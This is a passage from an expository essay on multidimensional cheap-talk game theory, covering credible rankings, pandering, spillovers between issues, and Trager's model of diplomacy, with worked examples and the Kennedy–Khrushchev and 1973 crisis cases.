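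Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove a general version of this. If the possible preferences and beliefs stay within fixed bounds and the issues are independent, an influential equilibrium always exists once there are enough issues. A liberal and a conservative who disagree about everything can therefore still tell each other something if they discuss enough issues.

The bounds are necessary because if each new issue matters only half as much as the one before, no two issues are ever comparable and a longer agenda doesn't help. The theorem also doesn't identify which pair will be comparable. It could be two minor issues, so two rivals could exchange honest views on fishing quotas and postal rates and still learn nothing about each other's views on territory.

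Grouping can also help. A professor who favours students from her own field cannot credibly compare them with students from other fields, but she can credibly rank the students within each group.

### Partial rankings

A sender may prefer to give an incomplete ranking. Suppose a professor has three students, and an employer will hire any student whose expected quality is at least 3/5. Each student's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The professor benefits from every hire, and benefits more when the student is good.

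| What the professor says | Expected quality of each student | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| A complete ranking | 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1 |
| Who the top two are, in no order | 5/8, 5/8, 1/4 | 2 |

Both kinds of ranking are credible. The professor prefers the partial one because grouping the best student with the second-best gets both hired. The employer prefers the complete one because its single hire is 0.15 above the threshold, while the two students it hires on the partial ranking are above it by a combined 0.05. In a very large class, a complete ranking would get 2/5 of the students hired, and naming a well-chosen top group would get 4/5 hired. Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest that this may be why highly ranked universities inflate grades or withhold them from employers.

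Some senders do better with a complete ranking than with any partial one, as the downstream state does under the squared losses of the river example.

Partial rankings also help when the listener has information of its own. If the employer interviews the candidates, the professor may be tempted to rank a weak student above a strong one who will interview well anyway. A complete ranking may then stop being credible, but in the kinds of game that Chakraborty and Harbaugh study, sorting the students into two groups remains credible if there are enough of them.

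### A speaker whose wishes do not depend on the truth

In the river example, the downstream state cares about the facts because it gains more from extra water when its wells are dry. Some speakers don't, such as a salesperson on commission who wants the sale whether or not the product is any good. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, prove that if such a speaker knows about two or more issues and the listener knows exactly what the speaker wants, an influential equilibrium always exists, however unequal the issues are.

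Their first example is a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It wants the audience to think both are serious, but for partisan reasons it cares four times as much about the first. Its payoff is 4a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the audience's estimates. If the network just said which scandal was worse, naming the first would bring a payoff of 3 and naming the second a payoff of 2, so it would always name the first and the audience would learn nothing.

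A credible message can be found by drawing the possible situations as a square and cutting it in two with a straight line through the centre. The network says which side of the line the truth lies on, and the audience's estimates become the averages of that side. Turning the line halfway around the centre swaps the two sides, so the message that first gave the network the higher payoff now gives the lower one. The payoffs change smoothly as the line turns, so at some angle in between they must be equal, and there the network has no reason to lie.

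With these numbers, the network plays up the second scandal when its seriousness exceeds 0.32 plus 0.36 times the seriousness of the first. The audience then raises its estimate of the second from 0.50 to 0.74 and lowers its estimate of the first to 0.44. If the network plays up the first scandal instead, the audience raises its estimate of the first only to 0.56 and lowers its estimate of the second to 0.26. The network gets a payoff of 2.5 from either message.

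The argument also covers a speaker who wants one estimate high and another low, such as a campaign that praises its own candidate and criticizes the opponent. In equilibrium, praising its own candidate also improves the audience's opinion of the opponent, and attacking the opponent lowers the audience's opinion of both candidates.

The network can keep dividing each half of the square in the same way. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that when the speaker's payoff is a weighted sum of N issues, as it is here, the audience can learn almost everything along all but one dimension. The exception is the weighted total that the speaker wants to push up. In the example, the audience's estimate of 4a₁ + a₂ stays at 2.5 however long the network talks.

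The speaker gains from being believed if it prefers one high estimate and one low one to two middling ones. A defence lawyer who needs to win over only one of two groups of jurors has this preference. In a simple version where each group votes on a different aspect of the case, telling the jury which aspect is weaker for the prosecution lowers the chance of a unanimous conviction from 25% to 22%. A prosecutor, who needs both groups, does better if the jurors learn nothing. Similarly, a politician who needs support from both camps has reason to stay vague.

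### How fragile these equilibria are

The news network tells the truth only because it is exactly indifferent. Suppose the audience knows only that the network's preference for the first scandal could be any ratio between 3.9 to 1 and 4.1 to 1. For any two messages, only a network with one particular ratio is indifferent. A network with any other ratio strictly prefers one of the messages and sends it regardless of the facts, so the audience learns nothing. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) cites a general proof that no informative equilibrium of this kind survives such slight uncertainty about what the sender wants.

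*Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008), an earlier version of the 2010 paper, showed that an influential equilibrium survives doubt about the speaker's preferences if one set of preferences is overwhelmingly likely, or if there are fewer possible sets of preferences than issues. For example, a car magazine that might secretly favour any of a few manufacturers can still speak credibly if it knows about enough separate features of the cars. Rival governments' doubts about each other's preferences rarely meet either condition.

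Others have tested different small changes, mostly in a simple setting with only two possible situations:

- Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023), gave the receiver a tiny amount of private information. The sender's best equilibrium survives only if it conveys nothing or sometimes reveals one of the situations outright.
- *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* let the sender care slightly about the truth. Some equilibria survive this and some don't, and Kuzmics (2025) and co-authors add that the sender can always get its best payoff from one that does.
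- *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) explains why caring a little can help. A sender who is indifferent to the facts does just as well by sending the same mix of messages at random, whereas a slight interest in the facts can make the informative strategy strictly better.

The two-issue river ranking is more robust, because an honest sender there strictly prefers telling the truth. Suppose b = 1 and the upstream state knows only that its neighbour might care up to 5% more about either issue. A downstream state that cares 5% more about water will wrongly name water only when power is ahead by less than 0.08, so most messages remain honest. This protection weakens as the conflict grows. With b = 10 it would name water even when power was ahead by 0.47, and with b = 100 it would always name water. Two rivals with large biases would need to know each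 other's priorities very precisely for the ranking to stay credible.

Lipnowski and Ravid's *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018) shows how well a sender can do when its preferences don't depend on the facts. Such a sender can reach a given payoff, above what it would get by saying nothing, exactly when some way of releasing information guarantees at least that payoff after every message. If this requires more information than the sender could credibly reveal, the sender can hold some back so that every message gives it the same payoff.

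### When speaker and listener nearly agree

A speaker with no favourite among the issues can still distort a ranking if the listener can choose to do nothing. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, study an adviser who recommends one of two projects to a decision maker. The adviser and the decision maker agree on what each project is worth, but if the decision maker rejects both, she gets a safe alternative and the adviser gets nothing.

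In their example, project 1 is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and project 2 is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. Project 2 is better on average. But if the adviser always names the better project, a recommendation of project 1 means it is worth 7, while a recommendation of project 2 means only that it is worth 5 on average. If the safe alternative is worth 5.2, the decision maker will accept project 1 and turn down project 2. An adviser who knows the projects are worth 1 and 4 will then recommend project 1, although both people would prefer project 2.

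In equilibrium the adviser does this a third of the time in that situation. This makes a recommendation of project 2 a little more believable, because the adviser now makes it less often when project 2 is worth only 4. The decision maker always accepts a recommendation of project 1 and accepts a recommendation of project 2 a quarter of the time. Che and colleagues use the word pandering for the adviser's tendency to lean towards whichever option looks better once recommended. The adviser panders more as the safe alternative becomes more attractive, and if that alternative is worth more than 5.5, the decision maker ignores the advice.

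Pandering matters for rivals because they can nearly always refuse to act. A state that wants the other side to do something may push the issue the other side is most willing to act on, even if another issue is more urgent for both.

Differences in priorities can also determine what the two sides are able to talk about. *Communicating about Endogenous Issues* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2026) models a sender and receiver who want exactly the same action but weigh mistakes differently, where the receiver has time to grasp only a few figures. For example, a firm's owner must set budgets for two products and cares mostly about the first, while the manager advising the owner cares mostly about the total. If the owner used the manager's figure only to set the first budget, the manager would inflate it whenever the second product needed more money. The manager can credibly report the total or the difference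 between the two budgets, but not the first budget, which is the figure the owner most wants. In this model, the agenda depends only on the sender's priorities.

### Comparative recommendations in the laboratory

Fewer experiments have tested comparative statements than one-issue talk. In *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts* (Chung and Harbaugh, 2019), 80 Indiana University students played a recommendation game for money, half as advisers and half as clients. One of two projects, A or B, was good and the other worthless, and only the adviser knew which. The client could follow the advice or take an alternative of random value. The adviser earned a commission only if the client chose A or B. The results below are from the last five of ten rounds in each version of the game.

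| Version | Recommended A when B was better | Recommended B when A was better | Clients who accepted A | Clients who accepted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal commissions | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Double commission on A, known to client | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Client unsure whether A pays double: advisers with double commission | 56% | 19% | 52% (all advisers) | 72% (all advisers) |
| Client unsure whether A pays double: advisers with equal commissions | 13% | 51% | 52% (all advisers) | 72% (all advisers) |

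With equal commissions the advisers were mostly honest, and clients took a recommended project 79% of the time, against the 50% that theory predicts without advice. The rate varied from 52% to 98% across the four sessions. It was lowest in the two sessions where one adviser kept lying for no gain, which shows that a few pointless lies can quickly make all the advisers less credible. Clients who heard a recommendation already knew that one project was good and only had to work out which, so the experiment did not test whether people can cope with a hidden common factor.

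When clients knew that advisers earned a double commission on A, advisers recommended A more often and clients discounted those recommendations, as the theory predicts. When commissions were secret, advisers with the double commission falsely recommended A even more often. Advisers with equal commissions knew that clients would distrust a recommendation of A, and when A was better they recommended B about half the time. Clients did not seem to discount recommendations of B enough. In a fourth version, a good A was worth more to clients than a good B. Advisers then recommended A more often than was honest, even though they earned the same from both projects. Che and colleagues had predicted this pandering.

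## When a message about the shared issue changes beliefs about the contested one

A lone sender can speak credibly along the direction of agreement only if its messages there do not change the receiver's action along the direction of conflict. Levy and Razin object in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2004) that this condition almost never holds exactly, and that when the conflict is very large, even a slight failure makes the messages useless.

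In the river example, a high need for power may be evidence of a drought, so the downstream state could get more water by exaggerating its need for power. Such a change in the receiver's belief or action on one issue, after a message about another, is a spillover. (A government that confided its fears about its own AI systems might likewise give away how advanced they are.)

Battaglini's two senders avoid this problem because each reports on a different direction. As Levy and Razin point out, the receiver already knows the facts along one sender's direction of conflict from the other sender's report, so nothing the first sender says can change the receiver's action there. But if the second sender has only rough information, the receiver can still learn about the contested direction from the first, and the spillover returns.

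### How much spillover it takes

In an invented example, the downstream state's need for power, x, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The state's loss is the square of the gap between x and the power it gets, a. It also wants as much water as possible, whatever the condition of its wells, and values each unit at k.

The upstream state wants to supply exactly what its neighbour needs of both. It knows that the expected need for water rises by r for each extra unit of need for power. It supplies its best estimate of x as power, so a power supply of a comes with a water supply of some base amount plus r·a. Leaving out the base amount, the downstream state's payoff is

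k·r·a − (a − x)²

If the upstream state believed every figure, a sender that overstated x by a small amount e would lose e² on power and gain k·r·e on water. With k = 1 and r = 0.2, an overstatement of 0.1 loses 0.01 and gains 0.02. Since e² shrinks faster than e, some small overstatement always brings a net gain when r is positive, so exact truth-telling cannot be an equilibrium.

The payoff can also be written as

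−(a − x − kr/2)² + krx + (kr/2)²

The last two terms do not depend on a, so the sender can't influence them. It therefore behaves exactly like a one-issue sender with a bias of kr/2, although it has no bias about power at all. The results of Crawford and Sobel's model carry over, including the threshold of 1/4 above which words convey nothing. With k = 1:

| Spillover r | Bias kr/2 | What the sender can convey about power | Receiver's average loss on power |
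|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the exact need | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | which of three ranges, with cutoffs at 2/15 and 7/15 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | whether the need is above 3/10 | 0.031 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | whether the need is above 1/10 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.25 or more | nothing | 0.083 |

When r = 0.2, a state that sends the message "high" gets 0.65 units of power, and one that sends "low" gets 0.15. Sending "high" also gets it 0.1 more water, because the upstream state expects a worse drought. A state that needs exactly 0.3 units of power does worse on power by 0.1 if it sends "high", and the extra water exactly makes up for this.

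The downstream state may know precisely how much water it needs, but it has no way to show whether the year is good or bad, because it wants more water either way.

Only the product of k and r matters. A spillover of 0.02 when each unit of water is worth 25 does as much damage as a spillover of 0.5 when each unit is worth 1. The more the sender cares about the contested issue, the smaller the spillover must be to limit the damage.

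When r is negative, the direction of the lie reverses. Suppose a region with many deep wells needs a lot of power for its pumps and little water from the river. A high need for power then suggests a low need for water, so the downstream state understates its need for power to keep its neighbour from cutting the water. With r = −0.2 and k = 1, it can credibly say only whether its need for power is above 7/10. The "high" message covers the shorter range because the state has an incentive to hide a high need.

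A sender that cannot predict how the receiver will reason has less incentive to lie. If the downstream state thinks the upstream state is equally likely to be using r = 0.2 or r = −0.2, it expects to gain no water on average by exaggerating in either direction, so it can report the exact figure.

The receiver's own information also helps. Suppose the upstream state can judge the wells from satellite images, and its estimate of the water shortage puts 60% of the weight on those images and 40% on the inference from power. A spillover of 0.5 then has the same effect as one of 0.2, so the downstream state can again say something credible about power. But this only raises the value of k at which communication fails. Levy and Razin conjecture that their conclusion about very large conflicts also holds when the receiver has some imperfect information of its own.

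### One lever for both issues

The same problem arises, even if the two needs are statistically unrelated, when the receiver has only one action with which to respond to both. Suppose the upstream state can send power only by running water through its turbines and on down the river, so that each unit of power comes with a unit of water. It wants to meet its neighbour's need for power, but each unit of water it gives up costs it c. The downstream state still values each unit at k. If the upstream state releases a, the losses are:

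- upstream state: (a − x)² + c·a, which is smallest at a = x − c/2
- downstream state: (a − x)² − k·a, which is smallest at a = x + k/2

The gap between the two ideals is (c + k)/2. If c and k are both 0.1, the gap is 0.1 and the sender can credibly reveal only whether its information falls above or below one cutoff. If both are 1/4 or more, it can convey nothing, even though the two states agree completely about power on its own. Better information about the wells would not help, because the link between the issues is physical. A coal plant would help if it let the upstream state send power without water. Levy and Razin note that their results can apply when the receiver's actions have fewer dimensions than the facts.

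A milder version of the difficulty appears even between parties who want the same thing. In an example from Lipnowski and Ravid, a school board must decide on curriculum and staffing, and the head of the teachers' union knows the best choice on both. The board cares mostly about the curriculum, the union head cares almost entirely about staffing, and the board has time to hear only one figure.

The best choices on the two issues tend to go together, with a correlation of ρ. If the union head reported the best curriculum figure, the board would set staffing at ρ times that figure. She would do better to report the best staffing figure divided by ρ, because the board would then get staffing exactly right. The most she can credibly say about the curriculum is the best curriculum figure minus ρ times the best staffing figure, which has no bearing on staffing. With a correlation of 0.5, the board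 would score 98.5 out of 100 if it learned the best curriculum figure, but it scores 73.5 with the adjusted figure.

Lipnowski and Ravid prove that in any equilibrium of their model, the issues under discussion must be statistically unrelated to the ones left out, and how much the sender minds an error on one set must not depend on errors on the other. The parties in their model always agree on the ideal action, so some way of dividing up the decision meets both requirements. Between rivals, the disagreement determines which dimension of the decision they can talk about, and the facts about that dimension may be statistically related to the facts about the contested one.

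### Why a very large conflict leaves little to say

Levy and Razin's model has one sender and a limited range of possible situations. The sender has the same bias in every situation and may care more about one issue than another. Levy and Razin ask what happens as the sender's ideal moves farther and farther from the receiver's in a fixed direction.

When the arrow is very long, a sender compares any two actions almost entirely by how far each lies along it. If one action were clearly further along, every sender would choose the message that brings it about, whatever the facts. So all the receiver's equilibrium actions must lie almost on a single line, in the direction of agreement. That line must pass through the receiver's original estimate, because the actions average out to that estimate.

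Levy and Razin also show that the boundary between situations where the sender prefers one message and those where it prefers another must run almost parallel to the arrow. The messages therefore divide the possible situations into parallel strips. The receiver's actions stay on the line only if the average situation in every strip also lies on it, so no message may change the receiver's estimate along the direction of conflict.

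This is possible in the perfectly balanced case of the first ranking example, where the two needs are independent and the downstream state has the same bias and the same weight on both. The two states disagree about the total supply but agree about the difference between the two supplies. The downstream state can therefore report the exact difference between its needs, and the upstream state will supply 1 unit in total, divided to match that difference. If the needs are 0.8 for water and 0.3 for power, the difference is 0.5, and the upstream state sends 0.75 of water and 0.25 of power. This works for a bias of any size, and the upstream state's average loss per issue is about 0.042, compared with 0.056 from a simple ranking.

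If the downstream state cares 10% more about water and has a very large bias, it will give up a unit of water only for at least about 1.1 units of power. So it will send a message favouring power only if that message brings a larger total supply than one favouring water. But the average total need is exactly 1 in every strip, wherever the upstream state draws the boundaries, so every message brings the same total supply. The downstream state therefore always sends the message that brings the most water, and the upstream state learns nothing.

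Communication breaks down in this example even though water and power are independent. For communication to work, the receiver's estimate along the direction of conflict must stay the same whatever the sender reports along the direction of agreement, and those directions depend on the sender's weights as well as its bias.

Levy and Razin (2004) conclude that informative equilibria are "non-generic" when the conflict is very large, meaning that they depend on an exact coincidence that a small change in the assumptions would destroy. Their proof requires each message to leave the receiver's estimate of the contested issue unchanged, and each boundary between strips to lie midway between the receiver's actions on either side of it. Whether boundaries lie midway depends only on how likely the different situations are along the direction of agreement. A slight change in how the contested estimate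 varies along that direction therefore moves the boundaries that meet the first requirement but not those that meet the second, so boundaries that met both no longer do.

The midway requirement and the conclusion are both too strict, however. Suppose the expected need for water is 0.8 when the need for power is below 0.1 or above 0.7, and 0.4 in between. If the downstream state says only whether its need for power is above 0.25, the upstream state expects a water need of 0.56 either way. The two power supplies are then 0.125 and 0.625, whose midpoint is 0.375, so a state at the cutoff strictly prefers to say "low". But when water matters a great deal, a tiny difference in water can offset that preference. With k = 100, the cutoff moves to about 0.2515, where saying "high" gets the state about 0.001 more water, which is enough to offset it. An informative equilibrium also exists for any larger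 k, and small changes in the numbers only shift the cutoff.

The published version makes a weaker claim, which this example does not contradict. In *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Levy and Razin (2007) say that talk on one dimension often reveals information about others, which limits communication. In their *Supplement* to the paper, they prove one such bound for a wide family of preferences. The bound depends on how the receiver's estimate on the contested direction varies along the direction of agreement. If that estimate crosses its overall average n times, then once the conflict is large enough, at most n actions account for nearly everything the receiver does.

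In the example with the cutoff near 0.25, the expected need for water crosses its average twice, at 0.1 and 0.7, so two actions are possible. A spillover that rises steadily, like r in the earlier example, crosses its average only once, so only one action is possible and the message conveys no information. The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds in probably the most natural case, where worse news on one issue always means worse news on the other.

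Recent work describes the favourable cases more exactly without overturning this. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) models a user who decides what data to give a machine-learning system whose owner has different aims. It proves that if the facts along the direction of agreement are independent of those along the direction of conflict, the user can reveal the first exactly and add whatever coarse information about the second the one-issue model allows. It also proves that some communication is possible, however large the bias, if the possible situations are spread evenly in all directions around their average.

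Both results assume that the parties give every dimension equal weight. Levy and Razin had shown that when situations are spread evenly over a disc, unequal weights leave no influential equilibrium once the conflict is large enough. In tests by Aryal and colleagues, reports designed to inform usually did at least as well as reports that the system ignored. They did worse on census data when the learning process was noisy, where Aryal and colleagues found large violations of the equilibrium conditions.

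### Why a ranking can survive

Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that rankings withstand small differences between the issues, while Levy and Razin argue that such differences ruin communication. Chakraborty and Harbaugh explain that the two results differ in what each holds constant. A ranking survives any given conflict if the issues are similar enough, but for any given difference between the issues, a large enough conflict can make it fail.

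Rearranging the condition on weights for ranking water and power gives a limit on bias. If the downstream state has the same bias b on both issues but gives one of them R times the weight of the other, the ranking works as long as b is below (R + 1)/(4(R − 1)).

| Extra weight on one issue | Largest bias at which the ranking still works |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 10% | 5.3 |
| 67% | 1 |
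| 200% | 0.5 |

A state with a bias of 1, which wants at least the maximum of both water and power, can still credibly rank the two when it cares 1.5 times as much about one as the other. Levy and Razin also found an informative equilibrium with biases of 0.4 and 0.3, where talk about either issue alone would convey nothing. This equilibrium survives small changes in the assumptions.

No state can get more water than the dam holds, so biases of 10 or 50 need some interpretation. Under squared losses, the larger the bias, the less the value of an extra unit depends on how much the state needs it. A bias of 50 means the state wants water about as badly in a wet year as in a drought. Its slight preference for one issue then outweighs anything it knows about the facts. To judge whether a rival can rank issues honestly, a government would need to know how much the facts affect what the rival wants,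 compared with how unequally the rival values the issues.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh's result for similar issues holds even when the needs are correlated. If water and power are alike in every respect, the message "water is the greater need" raises the estimate of the need for water by as much as it lowers the estimate of the need for power, so the downstream state gains nothing overall by reversing the order. But an issue on which rivals agree differs from one on which they compete, because the sender wants accuracy on the first and as much as possible on the second. The ranking theorems then offer little protection against misreporting, and the example with the bias of kr/2 is the better guide.

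### What a binding promise would change

The receiver causes the spillover by acting on everything it learns. If the upstream state could promise to release a fixed, average amount of water whatever it heard about power, it could believe the exact power figure, because the downstream state would get no extra water by exaggerating.

The price is that the upstream state ignores what the figure implies about water. With k = 1 and r = 0.2, this raises its average loss on water by only about 0.002, while its loss on power falls from 0.031 to zero. If the sender cares little about water and the two needs are closely linked, the promise can be a bad bargain. With k = 0.05 and r = 1, cheap talk leaves the upstream state with a combined loss of about 0.017, and fixing the water supply would raise this to 0.083. (These figures leave out the part of the water need that power gives no clue to, which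 is the same in either case.)

Levy and Razin suggest more generally that, when the conflict is very large, the receiver can learn more by committing in advance to actions that all lie on one line in the direction of agreement. They note that such a commitment doesn't help the receiver when the conflict is large and there is only one issue, because there is then no direction of agreement. Chakraborty and Harbaugh add that a receiver who can commit to a menu of actions and let the sender choose from it never does worse than one who relies on cheap talk.

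The promise has to be binding, because the upstream state will want to break it. With r = 0.2, a report that the neighbour needs only 0.1 units of power implies that its need for water is probably 0.08 below average, so the upstream state will want to hold some water back. If the downstream state expects this, it will stop making low reports and start exaggerating again.

Levy and Razin doubt that politicians can make such promises to lobbyists. Politicians leave office, and a lobbyist can't easily tell whether one member of a committee kept his word. Two governments that share a river have a better chance, because they can agree by treaty how to share the water before they talk about power. Their later messages about power would still be cheap talk, and would be credible only as long as both sides expected the treaty to hold.

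## Rival states that bargain over two issues

In the models so far, only one side knows something that the other doesn't, and only the listener acts. For example, if the upstream state sends too little water, the downstream state loses its crops and can do nothing about it. Between rival governments, each side is unsure how much the other cares about the issues, both can act, and a state that does not get its way may go to war. *Multidimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2011) models all three features and finds that cheap talk can still change what rivals believe and do.

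### Talk, then concessions, then war or peace

Suppose the downstream state now makes demands about water and power, and each issue is all or nothing. The model has three stages:

1. The downstream state sends a message that costs nothing.
2. The upstream state yields on water, on power, on both or on neither.
3. The downstream state chooses peace or war.

At peace, each state gets a fixed payoff minus its stake in every issue that goes against it. In war, it gets a different fixed payoff that does not depend on the issues. Each stake is either high or low. A state knows its own stakes, but its rival knows only how likely they are to be high.

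The downstream state would rather fight than lose an issue on which its stake is high. If both stakes are low, it would rather lose both issues than fight. The downstream state, which makes the threats, can therefore be one of four types: it would fight over both issues, only water, only power, or neither.

Trager (2010) notes in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, a draft of the same article, that the model applies equally when a state's final choice is whether to sign an agreement or walk away, rather than whether to go to war.

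If water is the only issue, the upstream state learns nothing from the message, as in the land dispute, because the downstream state wants its neighbour to yield whether or not it would itself fight.

### A worked example

In the two-issue case in Trager's draft, each state values peace with everything it wants at 50 and war at 20. A low stake is worth 5 to either state. A high stake is worth 35 to the downstream state and 15 to the upstream state. Each stake has a 40% chance of being low, independently of the others.

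In one equilibrium, a state that would fight over only one issue says so, while states that would fight over both or neither say "both matter".

If the upstream state hears "only water matters", it yields water and keeps power. This leaves it with at least 35, whereas refusing would lead to a war worth 20 to it.

If the upstream state hears "both matter", conceding one issue is useless, because the speaker would either fight over any issue it was refused or not fight at all. The claim is true with probability 36/52, or 69%, so refusing both issues brings the upstream state an average of 36/52 × 20 + 16/52 × 50 = 29.2. Yielding both leaves it with 40 if both of its stakes are low, 30 if one is, and 20 if neither is. It therefore refuses only when both its stakes are high, which happens 36% of the time, and yields both the other 64% of the time.

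The downstream state's average payoffs are then:

| The downstream state would fight over | Chance | Says "only water" | Says "only power" | Says "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both issues | 36% | 20 | 20 | **39.2** |
| Only water | 24% | **45** | 20 | 39.2 |
| Only power | 24% | 20 | **45** | 39.2 |
| Neither | 16% | 45 | 45 | **46.4** |

The bold figure in each row is that type's highest payoff, and it comes from the message that type sends in the equilibrium. A state that would fight only over water gets 45 if it admits this. If it claims both, it has a 64% chance of getting everything, worth 50, and a 36% chance of a war, worth 20, for an average of 39.2. It would risk a war over water for the sake of power, which is worth only 5 to it.

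A state that would fight over neither issue can afford to bluff. If the upstream state refuses, it simply backs down and keeps 40.

Before any talk, the upstream state thinks there is a 60% chance that its neighbour would fight over water. After the message "only water matters", it is certain. The message that both issues matter raises its belief that this is true from 36% to 69%, even though some of the states that send it are bluffing. The message has some credibility because a state that claims too much risks a refusal that leaves it at war. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's rankings, a speaker could show which need was greater but not that both were great.

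With talk, war breaks out only when both states have high stakes on both issues, which happens 13% of the time. Trager's comparison with a world without talk is less secure, because it depends on how a tie is broken. Without talk, an upstream state with one high stake and one low stake gets exactly 30 whether it yields only the low-stake issue or both. Trager assumes that it yields only one, in which case the upstream state yields both issues 16% of the time overall and the chance of war is 50%. If a state with mixed stakes yields both instead, the upstream state yields both issues 64% of the time overall and the chance of war is 22%. Raising the upstream state's low stake from 5 to 5.5 breaks the tie the way Trager assumes without disturbing the equilibrium, and lowering it to 4.5 breaks it the other way. At the original stakes, talk lowers the risk of war from 50% to 13% under Trager's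 assumption, and from 22% to 13% under the alternative.

### Why somebody always bluffs

Trager proves that the four types can never all identify themselves. The upstream state would yield nothing to a state that it knew would fight over neither issue. Suppose that another type had its own message, such as "only water matters". An upstream state that cared little about water would respond by yielding water. The state that would fight over neither issue would do better to send the same message, so the message would no longer identify a single type.

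So in every equilibrium, at least one message leaves the target unsure when its rival would fight. It is useful to know which message bluffers choose, because the target must discount that message.

### Why a firm opponent makes talk more precise

In the worked example, the upstream state would always give up one issue to avoid a war. Trager's general results instead assume an opponent that would rather fight than yield an issue in which it has a high stake.

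His numbers for this case again make peace worth 50 and war 20. High stakes are now 35 for both states. Low stakes are 8 for the downstream state and 12.5 for the upstream state. The downstream state has a 70% chance of a high stake on each issue. The upstream state has a 60% chance of a low stake on power, which means that it is probably willing to give power up. Let w be the chance that its stake in water is also low. (A footnote in the draft implies 40% for power, but the percentages Trager reports come out only with 60%.)

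A downstream state that would fight over neither issue can bluff that it would fight over power alone, which gives it a 0.6 chance of gaining 8, or over both issues, which gives it a 0.6w chance of gaining 16. Claiming both is better only if w is above 1/2.

When w is below 1/2, therefore, bluffers say "only power matters", because that demand is the most likely to succeed. Nobody bluffs about water or about both issues, so the upstream state can be certain that those claims are true, while it believes "only power matters" with 70% confidence. The claim to both issues is fully credible because a bluffer has little hope of winning everything from a firm opponent. According to the published abstract, states can sometimes convey with certainty that they will fight for both issues.

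A demand is more convincing when it concerns something the rival is unlikely to give up, because a state that cared little about that issue would have asked for something easier to get.

When w is above 1/2, the bluffers switch to "both matter". The upstream state is then 84% confident in that claim, up from 49% before any talk, and it can be certain that single-issue claims are true.

### Why a softer opponent can raise the risk of war

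As w rises further, a downstream state that would fight only over power is also tempted to exaggerate. If it tells the truth, it has a 60% chance of getting power, which leaves it with 42, and a 40% chance of war, for an average of 33.2. If it claims both issues, it has a 0.6w chance of getting everything and otherwise goes to war, for an average of 20 + 18w. Exaggerating gives it a higher average when w is above 0.73.

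The state then starts demanding water as well, since the upstream state will probably give it up. A state that says "both matter" would now certainly fight over power but might not fight over water. An upstream state with low stakes in both issues therefore yields power and hopes that its neighbour will let water go. This fails 70% of the time.

| Chance that the upstream state has a low stake in water | Risk of war without talk | Risk of war with talk |
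|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 73% |
| 50% | 74% | 53% |
| 70% | 73% | 43% |
| 75% | 72% | 63% |
| 95% | 70% | 58% |

Talk still helps in every row, but between the third row and the fourth, the risk of war rises by 20 percentage points as the upstream state becomes slightly more willing to give way. The size of this jump depends on the particular numbers used, because an upstream state with two low stakes only slightly prefers yielding power alone (25.25) to yielding both issues (25).

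Trager concludes that researchers who estimate the chance of war should not assume that a less resolved target always makes war less likely.

### Kennedy at Vienna, 1961

Trager's draft opens with a remark President Kennedy made to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at their summit in Vienna in June 1961: "We are not now talking about Laos." The United States had considered military action in Laos, and the two governments were still negotiating about the country. Kennedy was in effect admitting that Laos mattered less to him, to convince Khrushchev that he would not give way on Berlin.

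Trager argues that Washington might have won concessions on Laos and a nuclear test ban if it had been willing to compromise on Berlin. Passing these up gave the Soviets some evidence of how much it cared about Berlin. The evidence was stronger because Berlin was the issue the Soviets were least likely to concede. This fits Kennedy's remark to congressional leaders afterwards that Khrushchev had not seemed very interested in Laos.

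The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Kennedy separated the issues again in a private talk after lunch. He accepted that what to do about East Germany was Khrushchev's decision, but stressed that a peace treaty was different from the right of access to Berlin. This is close to the message "only water matters".

Khrushchev gave no sign that it had worked. He replied that he would meet force with force and would sign a treaty with East Germany in December unless the United States accepted an interim agreement. Kennedy wondered aloud whether Khrushchev thought the United States was not serious.

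Khrushchev may have believed more than he admitted, because leaders who are bargaining have reason to hide what they believe. December passed without a treaty, but by then Kennedy had called up reserves and East Germany had built the Berlin Wall, so it is hard to attribute that outcome to what was said in Vienna. Leaders clearly make the kind of statements Trager describes, but Vienna gives little evidence that rivals believe them.

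### The October 1973 crisis

Trager uses the Middle East war of 1973 to illustrate the claim that both issues matter. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. After a ceasefire, Israeli forces surrounded Egypt's Third Army. On 24 October, Brezhnev proposed to Nixon that their countries send troops to Egypt together, and said that the Soviet Union would have to consider acting alone if the United States refused (*Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*).

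On Trager's reading there were two issues, a joint force and a Soviet force, and Washington wanted neither. It could have accepted the joint force to make sure that the Soviets did not go in alone. By rejecting both, it risked getting its way on neither, so the Soviets could conclude that it was resolved on both, and they backed down. *Journal of A.F. Dobrynin*, the diary of the Soviet ambassador in Washington, reproduces Brezhnev's reply of 25 October, in which he wrote about sending observers, and notes that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was clearly satisfied with it.

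However, the United States did not rely on words. Nixon wrote in his memoirs, which the State Department's editors quote beneath Brezhnev's letter, "Words were not making our point—we needed action". American forces went to DEFCON III, a raised level of alert, on 25 October (Nixon Foundation, 2014). An alert is a costly signal, so we cannot tell from the crisis what the demand would have achieved without the alert.

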